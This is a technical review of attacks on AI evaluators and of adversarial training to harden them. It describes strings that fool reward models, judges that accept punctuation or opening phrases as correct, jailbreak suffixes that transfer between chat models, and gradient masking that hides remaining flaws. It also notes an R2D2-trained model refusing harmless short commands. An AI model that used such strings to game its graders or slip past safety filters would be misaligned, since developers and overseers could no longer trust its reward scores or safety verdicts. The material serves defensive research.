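The researchers searched for longer answers by running GCG on the smallest of the ten models, with a loss based on the reward instead of a target reply. The best single words had scored about 4.6. GCG's best three-token answer, an ordinary word with formatting marks around it, scored 9.4, and a longer answer in broken English scored 9.7. When GCG searched for low rewards, it found unreadable program code that scored about −17.

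In this experiment, gradient search for a *high* reward produced clumsy but relevant English, not the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. The difference could come from the model, the much shorter answers or the small number of searches. The paper doesn't compare GCG's answers with good ones, so its scores show what raises the reward but not whether the reward model ranks bad answers above good ones.

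### Judges

A judge can grade a text, choose the better of two, or say whether an answer is correct. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* covers the first two tasks. Its search works by trial, although Zhang and colleagues list it as gradient-based. The algorithm appends each word in an English word list to a small set of texts, keeps the word that raises the average score most, and repeats this for the next word. The result is one phrase intended to work on any text.

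The researchers ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, and tested the resulting phrases on other texts. Adding a four-word phrase to news summaries raised the model's average grade for them from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. With the phrase attached, almost any summary ranked first out of 16 (the average rank was 1.03). Grades for replies in a conversation rose from 2.93 to 4.63. Most of the words in these phrases are praise or describe the quality that the judge is grading, often in forms so rare that few people would use them.

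The same search had little effect when the judge compared two summaries. The attacked summary's average chance of winning rose from 50% to 51.3% for overall quality and to 57.1% for factual consistency. This is possibly because the judge was given each pair in both orders, so a phrase had to make it choose "A" when the attacked text came first and "B" when it came second. To test this, the researchers fixed the order and searched again. The best phrase moved the attacked summary from the middle rank of 8.5 to 6.2, compared with 7.0 when the judge was given both orders. Using both orders therefore explains only a small part of the robustness. The presence of a second text may matter more, since a phrase has to work whatever that text is.

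The attack phrases transferred unevenly to other judges. The phrase for summaries raised Llama-2-7B's average grade from 3.74 to 4.44, but slightly lowered the grades from Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. For conversations, the first three words of a phrase raised GPT-3.5's average from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth lowered it to 2.36, below the average without an attack. The paper suggests that longer phrases fit the peculiarities of the model used for the search. It also reports very strong transfer to GPT-3.5 when the judge grades how well a reply continues the conversation, but the printed averages, with and without the attack, are identical to those for FlanT5-xl, which is probably a copying error.

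The researchers also tried GCG, starting from the phrases they had already found. It made the best ones worse. Their average rank went from 1.03 to 2.42 for summaries and from 1.07 to 3.56 for conversations. GCG can accept a swap that raises the loss, which may be why the phrases got worse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well GCG would do from scratch. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that JudgeDeceiver, another optimisation-based attack, succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on four open models, while GCG suffixes worked only on the model used to find them.

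Judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect make even simpler mistakes. After their training run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues picked ten short strings by hand, without a search: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six phrases or headings that usually open a solution. They submitted each string as the whole answer, along with the question and the correct reference answer. On questions from many school and university subjects, the judges accepted these strings at very different rates:

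| Judge | Average share accepted | Share for the most successful string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one, so size alone doesn't protect a judge. o1's error rates were low on the first set of questions, but on a second set it accepted one of the opening phrases 10.8% of the time. Asking judges to reason before the verdict, or taking the majority of several verdicts, didn't reliably reduce the errors and sometimes increased them. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compares the answer with the reference, helped considerably.

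Li and colleagues used a beam search to find such strings automatically. For each of 50 questions, their algorithm starts with the 300 continuations to which the judge model assigns the highest probability and narrows these to five as the strings grow to seven tokens. It then submits each string as an answer and keeps those that change the judge's verdict from "No" to "Yes".

They report success rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of six judges and four question sets when one of these strings is the whole answer. These rates count a question as a success if *any* string in a large pool works, and one pool held 936 strings. The median rate for a single string was 30.3%. If different strings succeeded independently, ten median strings would be enough to flip 97% of the questions. The reported rates therefore fairly measure what a persistent attacker could do but greatly overstate the effect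 of one typical string.

The strings exploit at least two weaknesses. Li and colleagues removed every string that contained a special symbol, a chat-formatting marker, or a word referring to the answer or the verdict. The success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Ordinary text was enough to fool the Qwen judge. A common English word of agreement followed by a comma made it accept 50% to 87% of wrong answers, depending on the question set.

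The two papers report very different error rates for Omni-Judge. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a single opening phrase on 54.1% of the school and university questions. Li and colleagues tested the same ten strings on the same questions, and Omni-Judge accepted at least one of them on only 0.34% of the questions. The most likely reason is a difference in the prompts. Zhao and colleagues gave each specialised judge its own default prompt, whereas Li and colleagues describe a test with Omni-Judge's own template as a separate experiment, which suggests that their main test used a different prompt. In that separate experiment, the search found only 35 genuine adversarial strings, and each worked on one question. An error rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure it again.

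Some of these strings also inflate the scores that reward models give. Li and colleagues found strings using a small Llama judge, then tested them on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. On 100 examples where people had preferred another answer, the strings raised the share scoring at least 4 from 37.7% to 80.9%. The reward model already gave many of these answers high scores without the strings, but that doesn't explain such a large increase.

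### Safety classifiers

There is less evidence on safety classifiers. Token search works very well against ordinary text classifiers, such as those for news and film reviews, and many safety filters use the same kinds of model. A safety filter not trained against such attacks is therefore likely to be vulnerable, but this is an inference from a different task.

In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a filter that checks prompts before they reach a chat model. The trained filter recognised 97% to 100% of harmful prompts that GCG had produced. They measured this after adversarial training, so a developer can't infer from it how many errors a filter without this training would make.

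A search is a harder test of a filter when it targets the filter's own verdict, as in the search that *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* describes. A suffix that GCG optimises to make a chat model comply isn't designed to affect the filter, which still receives the harmful request in plain words. Search can also expose false positives. Jones and colleagues' search returned harmless text that a classifier marked as toxic.

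### What the errors have in common

| Study | Evaluator | Search method | Strings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward models | Reinforcement learning | Long and unreadable |
| *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* | Reward models | Exhaustive scoring; GCG for longer answers | Single words; broken English |
| *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* | Judges that grade or compare | Trial of every word in a list | Rare words, mostly praise |
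| Zhao and colleagues | Judges that mark answers | Chosen by hand after a collapsed training run | Punctuation and opening phrases |
| Li and colleagues | Judges that mark answers | Beam search over likely text | Short ordinary text and formatting markers |
| Altinisik and colleagues | Safety filter | GCG | Harmful prompts altered by token search |

The readable strings contain nothing that answers the question, but they resemble text that often accompanies a good answer. A worked solution usually starts with an opening phrase, and a text that deserves a high grade often appears near praise. An evaluator that has learned these associations can respond to such phrases without checking for a good answer.

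Nobody has found a similar explanation for the unreadable strings. One possible clue is special tokens, which a vocabulary contains for purposes other than ordinary text. Many of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge contain the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, and the gibberish about graduate students repeats a different, reserved special token. But special tokens can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues' example for the random permutation consists mainly of programming terms and fragments of several languages, and it earned an even higher reward. Removing special tokens from the input also didn't help Li and colleagues' Qwen judge, whose error rate went from 96% to 97%.

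Readable strings are also more likely to work on several evaluators. Zhao and colleagues' ten strings worked on judges from several companies, and Li and colleagues' strings worked across model families, although both sets largely failed on some specialised judges. The evidence so far suggests that unreadable strings transfer less well. Zhang and colleagues trained a new attacker for each reward model, and the survey reports that GCG suffixes failed to transfer between judges. If this pattern holds, developers can share a collection of readable strings but will have to search for unreadable ones separately for each evaluator.

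## How are the found inputs turned into training data?

A token search returns an input and the wrong output that the model gives for it. To train on that input, a developer has to supply the correct output, decide how often to repeat the search as the model changes, and mix the results with ordinary data.

### When the old label still holds

The easiest way to label an altered input is to keep its original label. This isn't safe when whole words are swapped, because that can reverse the meaning of a text. Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced the risk for character flips in HotFlip by allowing a flip only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary, since a misspelling seldom changes the topic of a news report but a different real word might.

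A suffix leaves the whole original text in place, so keeping the old label is usually safer. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers on inputs with ten-token GCG suffixes and assumed that a suffix never changes the correct label. The assumption holds by construction for two of their six tasks. One of these asks whether the first word of the prompt is longer than the second, which nothing added at the end can change. For the other four, which include detecting spam and judging film reviews, they checked a random sample by hand.

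The same reasoning applies to most of an evaluator's verdicts, such as "harmful" or "incorrect". Grades are less straightforward. If a judge marks essays from 1 to 10 for clarity, adding twenty meaningless tokens to the end of an essay should lower its mark, but nobody can say exactly how much without a rule.

Reward models mostly avoid this problem because developers usually train them on pairs of answers, where only the order matters. For a question $q$, a good answer $a^+$ and a bad answer $a^-$ with suffix $\delta$, the usual loss is

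$$-\log \sigma\big(r(q, a^+) - r(q, a^- + \delta)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.007 when the good answer scores 5 points higher, and about 16 when the bad answer scores 16 points higher. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by roughly 16 points on average on one reward model. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong. Because the loss depends only on the gap, nobody has to choose a target score for the gibberish.

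The ranking depends on which answer the gibberish is compared with. Gibberish is worse than a helpful answer but better than a fluent explanation of how to poison someone. If a developer always labels the coherent answer as better, the reward model could learn to prefer harmful text. Developers can skip new human labeling only if people have already approved the coherent answer.

A found input that keeps the label of the original example also keeps any error in that label. Howe and colleagues turned a set of human preferences between answers into two classification tasks, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Their smallest and largest classifiers reached only 59% to 71% accuracy without any attack. Some of the errors may come from labels on which people would disagree. When measuring attacks, Howe and colleagues counted only the examples that a model had classified correctly beforehand.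 A developer could filter training data the same way, to avoid spending compute on examples where the model's prediction already differs from the label.

### One example for each kind of model

In these invented examples, "[suffix]" stands for the string that a search would find.

| Model | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | "What is 17 × 6?" with the answers "102" and "96 [suffix]" | A higher score for "102" |
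| Safety classifier | "Write an email that tricks people into sending me their bank passwords [suffix]" | "Harmful" |
| Chat model | The same request and suffix | A refusal, and not a reply that begins "Sure, here is an email" |

The classifier needs only one instruction because it has two classes, so lowering the probability of "harmless" raises the probability of "harmful" by the same amount. The chat model can give countless replies, and making one compliant opening less likely may only make another more likely. It therefore needs a second instruction that makes the desired reply more likely.

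### HotFlip's training experiment

HotFlip was an early test of using token search to generate training data while the model trains. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a news classifier on 120,000 reports and altered each report using the classifier's current gradients. A full beam search for every report would have been too slow, so they computed the gradient once, ranked all the possible character flips, and made the best ones together, changing 20% of the characters. They left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to generate.

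For a report of 200 characters, this means 40 flips from one backward pass. A beam search of width 10 would need about 400 backward passes to make the same number of flips. The single-pass method produces weaker examples because each flip changes the effect of the others, which a single gradient doesn't capture.

They compared this training with two alternatives. One added random character changes instead of flips chosen by gradient, and the other added noise to the vectors that represent the characters. They then attacked all the classifiers with the full beam search.

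| Added to the training data | Error on unaltered reports | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise on the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random changes lowered the attack success rate by less than 3 percentage points, while training on HotFlip's flips lowered it by 29. Most of the improvement therefore comes from which characters the search chooses, and little from exposure to misspelt text. The classifier also became slightly more accurate on unaltered reports, labelling about 47 more of the 7,600 test reports correctly. Some of that gain may be chance, but there is no sign that the training reduced accuracy.

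After adversarial training, the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifier being trained on inputs from the shortcut search but tested against the beam search.

The evidence about labels also has a small gap. People could still read the altered reports, but the attack in the main experiments could change at most 10% of the characters, half the limit used in training. The human check therefore doesn't directly cover the training examples, though the lower error on unaltered reports suggests that the training labels were mostly right.

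### Between static and fully online data

Few developers have enough compute to run a full GCG search for every example at every training step. One compromise is to train in rounds, in which the developer attacks the current model, trains on the results, and then attacks the updated model. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers on 1,000 examples per round. They found that larger classifiers needed fewer examples than smaller ones to reach the same attack success rate, but more compute overall, because each search and each update takes more compute on a larger model. A developer with a large evaluator may therefore need fewer adversarial examples, but not less compute.

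*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method by Ge and colleagues that generated new attacks on a chat model four times during training. The paper's own method, R2D2, updates its attacks far more often. It keeps a fixed pool of adversarial examples and improves a few of them before each model update, instead of starting every search from scratch.

### How R2D2 works

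R2D2 trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests. The pool contains 180 cases, each consisting of a prompt that GCG can alter and a target reply that the attacker wants. One update of the model goes as follows:

1. Draw 8 cases at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each of them, against the model's current weights, to make the target reply more likely.
3. Compute two losses on the 8 improved cases and a third on ordinary conversations.
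4. Change the model's weights to lower the sum of the three losses.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 500 of these updates on Mistral 7B, an open model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. After every 50 updates, they reset 20% of the pool (36 cases) so that the search started over on them.

The first loss, the *away loss*, makes the attacker's target less likely. If $x$ is the prompt that GCG has altered and $t$ is the target reply, it is

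$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p(t \mid x)\big)$$

GCG raises $p(t \mid x)$, and the away loss lowers it. On its own, this loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so a model could satisfy it by repeating one token forever, as Jain and colleagues' model did.

The *toward loss* supplies the missing reply:

$$L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

Here $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed sentence of refusal, the same for every request. A model can still keep both losses low by refusing everything.

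The third loss, which Xhonneux and colleagues call the *utility loss*, is there to prevent this. It is the ordinary training loss for a chat model, the negative log-probability of a good reply $y$ to an ordinary request $u$:

$$L_{\text{utility}} = -\log p(y \mid u)$$

The requests and replies come from UltraChat, a large collection of instructional conversations. R2D2 adds the three losses with equal weight.

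The away loss can be too small to be useful when the target is long. Suppose the model gives each of the target's 20 tokens a probability of 0.8. It would write the full target if it always chose the most likely token. Yet the probability of the whole string is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 0.01, and the away loss is also about 0.01, so it hardly changes the model. Applied to each token separately, the same formula gives a loss of 1.6 at every position. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's formula in their own training, which perturbs token vectors instead of tokens, and got a considerably worse balance between safety and usefulness than with the plain log-probability of the target.

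The pool is the part of R2D2 worth borrowing for evaluators, because their ordinary training losses already do what the away and toward losses do. With two classes, $1 - p(\text{harmless})$ equals $p(\text{harmful})$, so a classifier's away and toward losses are equal. A developer who adapted R2D2 to a safety classifier would therefore need only the ordinary classification loss on the altered inputs, plus ordinary examples. A reward model's pairwise loss also does both jobs, because it raises the good answer's score relative to the bad one's.

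### What the pool saves and what it loses

Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one case for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. R2D2 uses 8 cases in each of 500 updates, or 4,000 in total. Searching for each one from scratch would take

$$4{,}000 \times 20 \text{ minutes} \approx 1{,}333 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

before any training of the model. The run with the persistent pool took 16 hours on eight A100s, which is 128 GPU-hours including the training.

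The search itself shrank much more than these totals suggest. At five steps per case, the whole run contains 20,000 steps of GCG. Starting all 4,000 cases fresh, at the standard 500 steps each, would take two million. The pool therefore cut the search to 1% of its full size, or about 13 GPU-hours at the speed that Mazeika and colleagues give for GCG alone. Most of the other 115 hours presumably went on training the model and on overheads. If so, R2D2 could have run several times as many search steps without a proportional rise in GPU-hours.

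Xhonneux and colleagues give a much higher estimate for R2D2, about 166 million passes through the model. They list 2,000 updates with a batch size of 256, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with 8 cases each. At 2,570 passes per case, Mazeika and colleagues' settings give about 10 million passes.

The saving lowers the quality of the suffixes. Dividing 20,000 steps among 180 cases gives about 111 steps each, compared with 500 in a standard search. Resets also discard a suffix's progress. Nine of the ten resets happen before the last update, so the run starts 504 searches altogether, and the average search gets only about 40 steps. Many of the suffixes probably don't work yet when the model trains on them. The model still learns to refuse those requests, but it would have learned much the same from the requests alone.

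R2D2's examples are also partly out of date. Each case comes up about once every 22 updates, and the five search steps it then gets can replace at most five tokens of its suffix. Most tokens in a suffix that stays in the pool therefore come from searches against earlier weights. HotFlip's classifier also trained on examples from a weak search, but those examples were fresh. Even so, GCG succeeded against R2D2's model in only about 6% of attempts.

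A persistent pool should suit evaluators better than chat models, because the training loop can check in one forward pass whether each case still works against an evaluator. It could then apply its search steps to cases that no longer work instead of drawing cases at random.

### Variety in the adversarial examples

Mazeika and colleagues reset part of the pool to make the suffixes more varied. Without resets, the model would train on the same 180 cases about 22 times each, and the search would keep making small changes to suffixes it had already found.

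The number of training examples is a poor measure of variety, because one suffix can go with many requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers (2025)* describes 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model, each optimised for a single request. Combining them with 741 harmful requests gave almost 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on at least 2% of the requests, or about 15 of them, although some were much stronger than others. But training on all these prompts exposes a model to only 1,200 suffixes, and it may learn to recognise only those.

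Discarding the results of failed searches would waste some usable training data. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests for each of four chat models, changing only the random seed. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests barely predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other, explaining less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. So a developer has no reason to try a suffix only on requests like the original.

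Suffixes can also vary in length. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks (2025)* describes training chat models on GCG suffixes of a fixed length, from 5 to 50 tokens depending on the run, and then testing them against suffixes of up to 120 tokens. The paper argues that training on short suffixes also helps against longer ones. Each example would then take less compute to produce, because GCG would test candidates on shorter inputs.

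### How much ordinary data to add

The objective that Mądry and colleagues proposed contains only attacked inputs. In practice, developers usually train on unaltered inputs as well. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, use a common form of this for classifiers:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\, L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)$$

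The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacked input counts relative to the original. If it is too low, the attacked inputs have little effect, and if it is too high, the classifier may lose accuracy on ordinary text. HotFlip added altered reports to the ordinary training batches, which suggests about one altered report for each original.

The content of the ordinary data matters as well as the amount. R2D2's model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, close to the 6.5 scored by a standard chat model built on the same base. But when Xhonneux and colleagues gave it harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in its training data, such as a short command to tell a story, it often refused. They concluded that it had overfitted to the grammar of the harmful requests. Training on the UltraChat conversations had preserved the model's general ability but had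 not taught it to distinguish harmless short commands from harmful ones.

A safety classifier can go wrong in the same way, and an imbalance in its labels adds a second risk. Suppose a developer has 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless texts and adds a suffixed copy of every harmful one. Two-thirds of the training data is now harmful, and every text with a suffix is labeled "harmful". The classifier can lower its loss by flagging anything that ends in odd tokens, including a harmless question with a garbled line of code pasted below it.

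The developer can remove that shortcut by adding suffixes to the harmless texts too and keeping their "harmless" label. Some of these suffixes should come from a search in the opposite direction, for strings that make the classifier flag harmless text. For a reward model, the developer can similarly put the same suffix on both answers and still rank the good one higher. This teaches the model to compare the answers despite the suffix. If only the bad answer had the suffix, the model might just learn to give gibberish low scores.

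### Do examples found on one model help to train another?

Sharing examples between models would save most of the computation needed for searching. Whether examples found on one model are useful for training another also matters when a developer updates an evaluator and keeps the old suffixes, because those were found on a different, though closely related, model.

Mazeika and colleagues made the widest comparison, though only for chat models. They used GCG to find suffixes that worked on four models at once (two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna, a model built on Llama 2), then tried the suffixes on other models. The attack success rates below are for 200 harmful requests.

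| Model tested | Suffixes found on the model itself | Suffixes found on the four other models | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B Chat | 79.5% | 48.4% | 7.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 80.5% | 64.0% | 14.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 56.0% | 82.4% | 41.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 90.5% | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | – | 45.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | – | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 2 | – | 1.2% | 0.0% |

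The last column is needed to interpret the others. Zephyr complied often with borrowed suffixes, but even more often without them. Borrowed suffixes raised compliance a lot on Qwen and Baichuan, though less than suffixes made for those models did. On GPT-4 they added only 4 points. Orca is the exception, since borrowed suffixes worked much better on it than those made for it. This may be partly because Orca, like all four source models, was built on Llama 2.

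Results on newer models suggest that suffixes transfer mainly within a model family. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments (2026)* reports that suffixes found on one Qwen3 model succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Ball and colleagues looked for the reason inside the models. They took the average internal activation on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones. The result, $v$, is a *refusal direction*, and other researchers had found that moving a model's activations along it makes refusal more likely. If $a$ is the activation on a request and $a_\delta$ the activation on the same request with suffix $\delta$, the *suffix push* is

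$$a \cdot v - a_\delta \cdot v$$

A large value means that the suffix moves the model far from refusing. This value was the best predictor of success on new requests for three of the four models. Raising it by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on a Qwen model and by about 3 on Llama 3.2, with the other factors held at their averages. Ball and colleagues also changed GCG's objective to reward larger values. The best setting raised the number of successes on Llama 3.2 from 552 to 855 in 40,000 combinations of request and suffix. The relationship therefore seems to be more than a correlation, though the success rate was still only about 2%.

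Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked better on Qwen than suffixes found on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. If evaluators behave similarly, a developer who wants to share examples should search on the most robust evaluator available. Each search would take longer, but its results would be useful on more models.

There is little evidence on whether attacks transfer between evaluators, and the results for GCG suffixes on judges are discouraging. Attacks transfer more easily between a model and a reduced copy of itself. He et al. generated attacks on a copy of a classifier with a quarter of the neurons removed from some layers, which cut the computation for each training step by about 20%. The attacks still worked on the full classifier when the copy kept the neurons that most affected the loss, but they were much weaker when the pruning was cruder. These attacks perturbed hidden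 states, so the result may not hold for strings of tokens.

Borrowed suffixes could be worth testing on a new evaluator even if few of them transfer, because each test takes one forward pass. At a success rate of 2%, a developer would need about 50 passes to find each working example, compared with 256,500 evaluations for a full GCG search. Suffixes that don't fool the new evaluator can be dropped, since training on them would change it little. If the evaluator gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01, compared with 3 when that probability is 5%. Screening finds only the errors that the two evaluators share, so the developer still has to run a search on the new evaluator to find the others.

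## Does a model trained on them withstand a new search?

A developer can test an adversarially trained model with the strings from its training data, but the model may have memorised them. The developer can rule out memorisation by using new strings found by searching the model from before that training, but these check only for errors the old model made. A new search on the trained model looks for errors it makes now. Only this third test is an adaptive attack, and it can give the opposite result from the other two.

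### The Purple Problem

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) provides the clearest example. The experiment gave chat models a single rule, never to write "purple" or "Purple". A text search shows whether a model has broken the rule, so the results don't depend on an automatic judge. In this respect, the experiment resembles a test of an evaluator with known labels.

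The models were Llama-IT (a version of the first Llama trained to follow instructions), Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, each with about 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions containing the word "purple", such as which basketball team wears purple, and two answers to each, one with the word and one without. Kim and colleagues trained the models on 2,841 of them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. On 285 test questions, the share of answers without "purple" was between 11% and 15% before training and 100% after.

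They then ran GCG on the DPO-trained models. They optimised each suffix on ten training questions to make the answer begin with "Purple". With these suffixes attached to the test questions, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. A larger set of ordinary training data slowed the search on Llama-IT, but with enough extra steps it still reduced the avoidance rate to zero.

For adversarial training, Kim and colleagues took ten suffixes found on the DPO-trained model (twenty, according to their appendix). They appended one at random to half of the training questions, left the other half unchanged and continued the DPO training. The table gives the share of answers without "purple" after this training, measured on validation questions for the training suffixes and on test questions for the rest.

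| Model | Suffixes used in training | New suffixes found on the earlier model | New suffixes found on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 99.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |

A developer who stopped at the new suffixes found on the earlier model would have reported a perfect defence.

The search succeeded against Llama-2-chat only after Kim and colleagues removed the *template*, the fixed formatting that normally marks where a user's message begins and ends. With the template in place, even 3,000 steps from a handwritten starting text only got the model to write the word in odd capitalisations, which the rule allows. Anyone who runs an open model can remove the template, but a user of a hosted service usually can't. So one of the three models did withstand a new search in the form most people would use. Llama-2-chat was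 already an unusually hard target, since GCG had needed a handwritten starting text even before the adversarial training.

Llama-IT took more computation to attack after adversarial training. GCG needed 20 tokens and 100 steps on the original model, 100 tokens and 500 steps after DPO, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after adversarial training. Measured roughly as tokens multiplied by steps, the computation rose 25-fold with DPO and about another 14-fold with adversarial training. The true increase is smaller, because the model also has to process the question at every step. On Vicuna, however, the suffix length stayed at 100 tokens and the number of steps fell from 1,000 to 500. Some of that fall may be luck, because the figures after DPO are averages over 30 suffixes, while those after adversarial training are for the single best suffix. But there is no sign that adversarial training made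 Vicuna harder to attack.

Adversarial training also undid some of the earlier training. Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and counted how often the models avoided "violet", the French word for purple. This share fell from 98.2% to 68.1% on Llama-IT and from 98.6% to 73.3% on Llama-2-chat. On Vicuna it fell from 99.6% to 24.6%, almost exactly its level before any training against the word.

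### Are the errors gone or only harder to find?

R2D2, which keeps updating its suffixes against the current weights, did much better against a new search. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG on the finished chat model, the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time across all behaviours, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version.

The fresher training examples may explain part of the difference from the Purple Problem, but the attackers also weren't equally persistent. Kim and colleagues lengthened the suffix and added steps until the attack worked, whereas HarmBench standardises the settings to compare many models. A longer suffix might have done better against R2D2's model.

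Mazeika and colleagues also plotted GCG's loss during the search. It stayed high on the model trained with R2D2, but not on Zephyr, a chat model built on the same base without this training. The high loss shows that GCG was failing to make the target reply likely. This could mean that no suffix can do so, or that such suffixes exist but the gradient no longer leads to them.

R2D2's advantage is largest against GCG, the algorithm used to train it, which is one reason to suspect that the second explanation is right. Both Llama 2 models are about five times as vulnerable to GCG as R2D2's model, yet both had lower average success rates across all the attacks Mazeika and colleagues tested. Stronger attacks developed later succeeded against R2D2's model far more often than GCG had.

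A search is *masked* when the model still makes errors but the search can no longer find them. This can happen in a classifier for a purely numerical reason. Suppose training has raised the logit for "harmful" on some text to 30 above the logit for "harmless". The loss on the correct label is then

$$\log(1 + e^{-30}) \approx 10^{-13}$$

In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this loss rounds to exactly zero whenever the gap is above about 17. An attacker who tries to raise the loss therefore can't tell a swap that narrows the gap from 30 to 20 from one that does nothing. An attacker who uses the gap itself, as in Guo and colleagues' margin loss, sees an improvement of 10. The first search fails and the second may succeed, even though the classifier and its errors are the same. Adversarial training tends to widen these gaps, so a developer who measures its effect with the wrong loss could mistake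 masking for robustness.

*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) gives a possible example with a different training method. It trained very small language models on children's stories, both to predict the next token and to produce gradients from which the input tokens could be recovered. GCG then searched for nonsense text that made a given continuation more likely than the real preceding text did. It succeeded 95.9% of the time on an ordinary model and between 82.8% and 89.3% of the time on five variants of the method. On a sixth variant, which recovered hidden tokens directly from the gradient values, it succeeded only 0.8% of the time.

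Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the training from the start and got the same result. They suggest that this variant may be close to robust, at least against gradient-based attacks, and say that it needs deeper investigation. But their method changes the gradient that GCG follows, so the search could also be missing attacks that still work. They ran only GCG on these models, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

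An attack that doesn't use gradients is a better check for gradient masking. Gabrielli and colleagues included one, called Square, in a preliminary experiment on a classifier of product reviews. A related training objective made the classifier more robust to Square as well as to the gradient-based attacks. This is evidence against masking in that experiment, although the attacks changed the classifier's hidden states rather than its input text.

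### Repeated attacks on classifiers

Howe and colleagues provide the closest evidence on evaluators, because the classifier in their helpfulness and harmlessness tasks compares two conversations, much as a judge compares answers.

Making a classifier larger did not reliably protect it on its own. A ten-step GCG search succeeded almost 100% of the time on the smallest film-review classifier, which had 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time on one with about 12 billion. But in spam detection, the attack worked better on a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

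Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training helped models of every size they tested. In each round, they added 200 new GCG examples to a growing pool. They took at most 800 of the round's 1,000 training examples from this pool, favouring recent ones and those with a high loss. They also lengthened the search from 8 to 64 steps as training went on, because short searches stopped finding errors.

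On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the success rate of new searches against the trained classifiers from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every classifier size. The robustness also held against searches of 128 steps, twice as long as any used in training. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger classifiers kept any initial advantage but did not extend it.

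This is a much better result than in the Purple Problem. The classifiers trained on new examples in every round, each with its own suffix, while Kim and colleagues used one small set of suffixes throughout. But the attack on the classifiers was also weaker. A search of 128 steps with 128 candidates each makes about 16,500 model evaluations, 6% of the 256,500 in a standard GCG search. The suffix was always ten tokens long, whereas GCG needed 300 tokens to break Llama-IT after adversarial training.

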